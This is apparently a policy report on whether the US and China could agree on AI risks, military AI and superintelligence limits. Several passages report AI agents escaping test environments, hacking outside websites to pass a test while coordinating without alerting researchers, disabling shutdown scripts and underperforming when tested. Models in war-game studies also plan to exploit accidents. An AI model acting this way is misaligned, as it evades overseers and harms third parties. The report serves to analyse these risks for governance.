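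TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with help from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework recommends that humans make the final decision at critical stages, that developers exclude data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, and that "circuit breakers and one-click control" stop an AI in an extreme situation.

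An off-switch is a weak safeguard against an AI that seeks power, because such an AI would have a reason to disable it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes close to acknowledging this. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately did badly when they detected a test. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

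The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi arrived in Washington. It is guidance, not law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising companies (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

China's list of risks is much longer than any Washington would sign. The Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* notes that the list also covers illegal political content, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The supply-chain risks in version 3.0 include countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. If American negotiators agreed to work through the whole list, they would have to discuss US chip policy.

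The list also doesn't show how much each risk worries Beijing. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and observe that the desire to control political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. One major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China, a newsletter).

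Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety, but they set no risk thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested recent models for dangers such as hacking, deception and self-replication, and found that none crossed a red line.

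### What Washington tests for

The Trump administration kept CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, but removed "safety" from its name in June 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek covered both safeguards and political content. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. Chinese engineers could rerun the safeguard test and might accept the result,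 but they could not accept the finding about narratives without criticising their own government, so a joint programme would have to leave that test out.

National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that a voluntary framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, lists the ability to shut down or modify a system among its practical safety measures. But the most prominent American warnings about losing control come from company staff. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)), while the president compares such warnings to hoaxes. When reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about these remarks, its spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

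So Beijing is officially more willing than Washington to discuss loss of control, but it may not be willing to give up more to prevent it. A government that has published a framework on the risk still has reason to race if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

Both sides list cyberattacks as a risk, but each mostly fears attacks by the other. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Washington has worried about Chinese hackers for two decades. The two governments could agree that AI makes hacking more dangerous and still both want the best hacking tools. Loss of control is different, because neither government gains if the other can no longer control its AI.

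Neither set of documents helps much with military AI. China's framework is a civilian document with no chapter on the armed forces. But in September Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. In the Pentagon's strategy, moving too slowly is the greater danger.

### Scientists agree more than governments do

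Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them (Outlook India). Joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists support his view. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between the two groups, began in 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five red lines: no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

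The people who attend such meetings are mostly already worried, so their agreement shows little about what their governments think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a better guide to the evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They found early signs of behaviour that could lead to loss of control, but judged that current systems were not yet capable enough to cause it, and they reported wide disagreement about how likely it is. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. China was among the report's backers, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back this one.

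The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI too. Its 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, who serve as individuals. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, so Washington is unlikely to accept its findings as the basis for a deal with China, however good they are.

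The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, reviewed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Chinese broadcaster 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026).

### The agents that got out

That break-in probably did more than any of these reports to give the two governments a common subject to discuss. More than 1,200 agents coordinated on a makeshift message board to pass OpenAI's test (National Law Review). No agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal (The Straits Times).

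Chinese officials followed the story closely. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned of frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the framework described a model that had broken into an outside system to improve its test score. The framework didn't name the company or the country, which makes the case easier for the two governments to discuss.

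China had its own warning in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, got round the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face investigated its intruders with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the American models it tried were too restricted to be much use.

These cases are stronger evidence than any framework that the two countries share a problem, because nobody ordered the attacks and models from both countries were involved. They do not show that either government takes superintelligence more seriously. Because the agents were cheating on a test, a government could respond by demanding stronger test environments while continuing to build more capable models, as both have done so far.

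### Language models in war games

Military AI has produced no comparable public incident, so researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from talks to nuclear attack. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a conflict. A few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

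*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams. Both were asked to advise an American president in the same scenario, a crisis with China over Taiwan. The experts and models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference.

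Both experiments used models that are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer game. Two models led rival nuclear powers in each of 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and acted at the same time.

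At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move that the game's random accidents then escalated. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they did about 7 per cent of the time.

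GPT-5.2's results show why a single test can mislead, since the model would have seemed cautious to anyone who tested it only in games without a deadline. In those games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

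The accidents are also relevant to the design of an incident channel. When one occurred, only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. Some models then produced plans to exploit the mistake, on the grounds that the opponent would now think them reckless. A government could likewise be tempted not to report a runaway agent because the other side's fear was useful.

Games like these can reveal a model's habits and how easily a change of wording alters them, but not how often a real command system would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne's states were fictional, he gave the leaders personalities, including one who was fond of risk, and in some scenarios he told a model that its opportunity might not come again. The game kept score and always produced a winner, whereas real leaders can settle for a draw. A model may also recognise that a scenario is fiction and respond as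 if it were writing a thriller. Payne had no human players under the same rules, so nobody knows whether officers in this game would have used fewer weapons. Nobody outside the armed forces knows whether their software resembles a commercial chatbot. As Payne writes, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The models' failure to make concessions is more worrying than their nuclear strikes, because it matters even if a human makes the decision. Suppose a decision-support system gives a commander three options and, like Payne's models, never suggests a concession. The commander can reject all three, but under pressure would probably pick one, and that choice would satisfy any promise of human control. Developers could check for this quite easily by counting how often their systems propose backing down.

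All three models Payne tested were American. The obvious next experiment is to run the same game with Chinese models, in both English and Chinese, and have researchers from both countries agree on the scenarios beforehand.

### Geneva, 1958

Scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions before the test-ban talks. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They only had to settle what their governments could detect, and the decision on whether to ban the tests would come later.

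The experts took the methods of detection one at a time (sound waves in the air, radioactive debris, tremors in the ground and radio signals) and agreed on what each could pick up and at what distance. They then combined the methods into a single design, with about 170 stations on land and ten ships, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban.

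The evidence on underground tests was the weak part. Most of it came from a single American explosion in Nevada the year before. New American tests that autumn showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States presented the new figures in January 1959, the Soviet Union suspected it of trying to back out of a settled conclusion. Experts met again at the end of that year and failed to agree.

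The conference succeeded because it addressed a narrow technical question and the scientists settled on methods before anyone argued about policy. Its mistake was having no procedure for revising the answer. AI testers would need one from the start, since a new model can make their results obsolete within months.

### What would an agreed assessment consist of?

The closest equivalent would be a small technical group from both countries that starts with one question, such as whether a model lets people shut it down. The group would first write a common test that specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of runs and what counts as a failure.

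Two honest laboratories could report opposite results about the same model if they run a test too few times, and each might accuse the other of lying. If a model disables its shutdown script in 2 per cent of attempts, a laboratory that runs the test 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it happen. With 200 runs, the chance falls below 2 per cent.

Next, both sides would run the test on the same models and exchange the results. They could start with open models, so neither government would have to hand anything over. If the results differed, the engineers would compare logs until they found out why. It would make sense to discuss unreleased models only after both sides' methods produced the same results on open ones.

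The group would then continue, replacing tests that models have learned to recognise and explaining new incidents to the officials who run the incident channel. Gilad Abiri notes in Caixin that incident reports only help after something has gone wrong. Shared tests could catch some problems before a model's release.

Some groundwork exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists assessing loss of control and building secure places to test models among its shared priorities. Since 2024 the United States has belonged to a network of government testing institutes that runs joint exercises, but China is not a member. China's domestic system is supposed to combine companies' self-assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, but an official at the internet regulator's technical centre told state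 media that routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors and weak safeguards was still missing (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

American experts who discussed the dialogue at Brookings in October would start small too. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the study of version 2.0, suggested technical exchanges on loss of control, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build test environments that can contain a model. Kyle Chan preferred "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He is right that they lack data, but that is also the best argument for common tests, which would produce some.

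### Does sharing tests give too much away?

Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release could grow into something like this, but test results reveal capabilities. A government that shared its results on an unreleased model would show its rival how far ahead it was, and a good score on a hacking test would reveal some of what the model could do as a weapon. The same trade-off between transparency and security makes weapons inspections hard to agree on.

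How serious this is depends on what they share.

| What one side shares | What the other side learns |
|---|---|
| Design of a secure test environment | Little about capability, but perhaps how to escape from it |
| Shutdown test and its results on open models | Almost nothing secret |
| Questions about making pathogens | Dangerous knowledge, and the answers a model should hide to pass |
| Hacking results for an unreleased model | How well that country could attack |

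*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, predicts that governments will keep some evaluations classified while scientists standardise others for open use. The table suggests that the open evaluations could include most tests of whether a model obeys its operators, but few tests of how much damage it could do. The two governments could still tell each other that they run classified tests of potential damage and which dangers those tests cover.

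Even the safe exchanges would be unequal. Most Chinese models are open, so CAISI can already test them without asking, as it did with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, so Beijing would gain more from access to them than Washington would gain in return, and American officials who fear helping a competitor will point this out. Washington lacks information about unreleased Chinese models and about accidents inside Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories are reluctant to report accidents, so the first useful trade might be an exchange of frank accounts of how Kimi K3 got around its controls and what went wrong at OpenAI.

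## Why have multilateral talks on military AI produced no treaty?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block binding rules, which neither wants. Other forums can proceed without them, but can adopt only non-binding texts. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend two more years developing "an instrument", and left open whether it will be a treaty.

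### The forums and their rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a separate protocol for each type, such as mines or incendiary weapons. The United States, China and Russia all belong, and decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. The parties have agreed on restrictions under this rule, including a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but they have not restricted another weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996.

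The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their review conference in December 2021, most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which found little support, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks.

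The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no country can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two votes on AI in December 2025. The Assembly voted 167 to 5 to arrange informal exchanges on military AI, and 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to call for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States and Russia voted against both. Britain and France also opposed the nuclear resolution, despite their 2022 pledge with the United States on human control. The resolution goes further than that pledge because it covers whole systems, not only the final decision.

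On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all members debate disarmament before the full Assembly votes, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Under Biden, the United States had voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, and the first on military AI, in 2024.

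The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a general call to action in The Hague that February. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" with a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States signed it, but China refused. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

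In The Hague, the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should review weapons for legality, test them, train their operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have joined, but China and Russia have not. The first version also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped from the final text of November 2023. The remaining measures are close to existing Pentagon policy, so China had little reason to sign a text that required little change from the United States.

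### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023, the CCW parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft provisions for a treaty, but its mandate did not commit the parties to adopting one.

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies to it, and requires control and human judgement to ensure its use is lawful. It also includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

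The group took years to agree on the description. A draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes weapons combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Another United Nations transcript shows that on the last day of the talks, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the final version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A drone that people normally steer would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets on its own.

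The description excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves. In den Bosch's example, the group is a particular formation that they have identified. If an officer picks out one column of tanks and sends drones to destroy it, the drones seem to fall outside the description, but they fall within it if he sends them to look for any tanks in the area, because the drones then select which tanks to attack.

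The United States and China both joined the consensus. Their national definitions of an autonomous weapon remain far apart, so the agreed text is the closest they have to a shared one. The text is provisional and does not specify which of these weapons to ban.

The week after the text was agreed, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Neither country named the delegations responsible, but RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* does. It cites the outlet's own report from late September that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. This account is second-hand, but it fits the complaints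 from Austria and Panama. If it is right, the United States rejected in September a rule very like the one Bessent seemed to describe after Shenzhen, when he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision.

Some governments also made sure the text could not become a treaty without their consent. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" only restated obligations each state already had. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

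### Five days in Geneva

The review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating binding rules. Campaigners wanted the negotiators to finish within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

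The conference could not adopt an agenda on the first day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end, and no other state supported the demand (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). A Russian delegate also promised the conference's president his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

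Russia's objection was predictable, since it had raised the same one at the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024. Both meetings went ahead only in informal mode (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*; Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting skipped the general debate and ended after 31 minutes. Campaigners thought that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its war in Ukraine. The dispute used up time that the conference needed for the treaty.

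The talks ran overnight and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Negotiators spent hours on a handful of words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said some delegations would not accept one of them, "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the experts will "elaborate" an instrument instead. They have until 2028, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

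The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol (A News). They will again decide by consensus, so any party can still block the text or its legal form. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (A News), as it also was under the mandate the experts had just completed. The main gain is that they are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than just the elements of one. The United States also had to accept a much shorter timetable than the five years it wanted.

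### Who blocked what?

Russia did most to obstruct the conference. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report, says diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept. This is consistent with Russia's public position in September, when its delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, praised the advantages of autonomous weapons and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

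The American objection was narrower. The United States was willing to keep talking and even to write an instrument, but not to be bound by it. In September its delegate asked for more meetings each year, a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law of war. If Russia had given way in November, the United States would probably have blocked a binding mandate itself, since it had voted against one in New York three weeks earlier.

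China's position is less clear. Antena 3 includes it among the countries that expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. But in a statement of a few sentences in September, the Chinese delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and did not mention binding rules. A working paper from China (2025) calls the convention "irreplaceable" but describes it cautiously as a place for agreeing on "possible recommendations on options". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In 2021, China called for a ban only on using autonomous weapons, not on developing them.

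There is no sign that China blocked anything in Geneva. It did not need to, because Russia and the United States were certain to stop a binding mandate, and China could appear more reasonable than both without giving anything up. Nobody will know how firm China's support is until Russia or the United States changes its position.

Reports disagree even about whether France and Germany, both American allies, support a binding law. Antena 3 lists them among the countries that opposed one, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. The confusion may come from France's statement in September, in which it said that the next mandate could be one for negotiations but offered to accept whatever could win consensus.

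The table shows how the United States and China have voted or signed in each forum.

| Date | Forum and text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Summit in The Hague: call to action | Signed | Signed |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Led it | Did not join |
| December 2023 | General Assembly: autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Summit in Seoul: blueprint | Signed | Did not sign |
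| December 2025 | General Assembly: AI in nuclear command | Against | Not among the nine against |
| December 2025 | General Assembly: military AI | Against | Neither against nor abstaining, so probably for |
| February 2026 | Summit in A Coruña: final document | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| September 2026 | CCW experts: elements of an instrument | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| October 2026 | First Committee: negotiate on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
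| November 2026 | CCW: elaborate an instrument by 2028 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

Since Trump returned to office, the United States has become much less willing to sign even non-binding texts. China signs or votes for general statements but has avoided the more detailed texts, apart from the experts' report.

### A treaty without the major powers

The countries that want a treaty could start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

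That is a very thin majority, and some of the 66 may have liked the text less after the September changes. The article also lets opponents attend. New protocols must be adopted in the same way as the original convention, which negotiators adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could insist on its veto again.

The General Assembly can get around this by adopting a treaty by majority vote. It did so in 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. A major power may therefore join a treaty it did not vote for, though China joining alone would do little to bring about an agreement with the United States.

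Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch notes that states can agree on such treaties in 15 months (RBC-Ukraine). The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty.

The landmine treaty influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States has bought no new anti-personnel mines since 1997 and for years hardly used any. But that restraint weakened once a major war began. Washington sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines there the next year. Five NATO members bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) then left the landmine treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was using freely.

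A treaty like the ban on anti-personnel mines would be harder to sustain for autonomous weapons. Many armies could manage without mines, but they increasingly see autonomous drones as essential. Most of the leading producers would also be outside the treaty at the start. Campaigners could still make it shameful to use weapons that hunt people, which might restrain some governments, but only if people can tell when such weapons have been used. A mine is recognisable after it explodes, whereas the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

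A separate treaty can also make it harder to compromise with the major powers. In 2011 the United States and other producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned older cluster munitions. About 50 countries, most of which had accepted the complete ban of 2008, rejected it because it would have given newer ones legal approval. Their argument was good, but the rejection left the largest stockpiles under no treaty limits.

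Even some governments that want negotiations want to keep them in the CCW. In a September statement, South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because only the CCW brings the main military powers together with everyone else. This objection is decisive for an agreement between the United States and China, because a treaty that neither joins might protect civilians in other wars but would not restrict the weapons the two would use against each other.

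### Should Washington and Beijing start alone?

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have already agreed on something that they would not accept in larger groups. China refused to sign the Seoul blueprint in September 2024, then accepted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima two months later, though it may have rejected the blueprint for other reasons. Two governments can also draft a commitment narrow enough for both to accept, and Russia cannot stop them by objecting to the agenda. They may be a little franker about their command systems without 126 other delegations present.

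A multilateral treaty can start with a draft agreed by two countries. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and they did the same for the Biological Weapons Convention four years later. Other countries then demanded changes, including the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament, which was missing from the 1967 drafts. A joint American and Chinese draft on military AI would have similar influence in Geneva, and Russia would find it much harder to hold out against both countries.

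Russia is also the main argument against a US-China limit on autonomous weapons. It is fighting a large war in which both sides are making their drones more autonomous, and the United States would not give up weapons that Russia kept. Without Russia, the limit would have the same weakness as the INF Treaty, which did not bind China. Russia's absence would weaken a US-China rule about nuclear decisions much less.

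Smaller countries worry instead that two powers that both want freedom to build these weapons may write rules that permit whatever they already plan. The deletions of September suggest they are right to worry. Bilateral talks can also become an excuse for refusing a binding treaty. In Geneva, the American delegation declined to accept one while mentioning that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that same week (Antena 3).

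The two governments could reduce both problems by using the experts' report as their starting point. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, it exists in writing, and diplomats from both countries have worked on every paragraph. Their defence officials could first say whether a person must check a target identified by AI before anyone attacks it, a requirement that reportedly disappeared in September. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation correctly, both presidents have already agreed to require this check, at least for major operations.

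## What would an agreement on superintelligence contain?

The most detailed draft would stop anyone from training new frontier models, restrict research that makes AI more capable, and put the United States and China jointly in charge. Most other proposals would require much less, and some would require only help in preparing a slowdown. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, and Beijing rejected the best-known American call for a slower pace.

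### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. In November 2025 four members of its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles and a commentary on each.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so a second clause presumes that anyone who trains a model above the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company could not excuse a forbidden training run by saying it was building a coding assistant.

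| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, if the run continues the training of an existing model | Banned |

A training run of 10²⁴ operations is small by current standards. GPT-4 (2023) took about twenty times as much computation by the usual outside estimate, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, because copies of many are public and nobody can recall them.

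Governments can enforce a cap on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft covers every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days each country would have to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register the chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 chips running at half their top speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. It is very low compared with the American export rule of November 2026, which lets a Chinese company use nearly fifty times as much computing power in a foreign data centre before the supplier needs a licence.

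Better algorithms would gradually undermine this cap, as they would any other. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability in language models has fallen about threefold each year, and a single invention can bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training on small scattered clusters, or improve AI chips. The technical body that runs the agreement would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, would stay legal.

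The research limits would probably be the hardest part for the United States to accept. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. But American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a wartime military project, whereas universities worldwide already teach the methods behind modern AI.

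### Who would decide, and what would happen to violators?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

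A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. Read literally, the consensus rule means the council could not find the United States or China in violation, or order a surprise inspection of either, without that country's consent.

The draft authorises a country to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The country should try sanctions first unless there is no time. It must say publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

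The draft effectively turns the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe into a treaty provision. The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe between nuclear powers. An American missile strike on a data centre in Inner Mongolia would be an attack on China, even if Beijing had promised not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

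The agreement has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. This could take decades, according to the paper. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to join an agreement if leaving it would mean giving up its AI industry.

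The draft may also be out of date already. It limits training but lets existing models run, which makes sense only if those models cannot do much AI research themselves. Once they can, Scher and colleagues write, governments would also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive rules. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in a letter that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

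### A treaty that waits for the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes that governments sign a treaty now that would require them to stop AI development only if models turn out to have dangerous abilities (Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*). The idea of such "if-then commitments" comes from a 2024 article in the journal *Science*. The Western scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it with colleagues including three prominent Chinese experts, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan.

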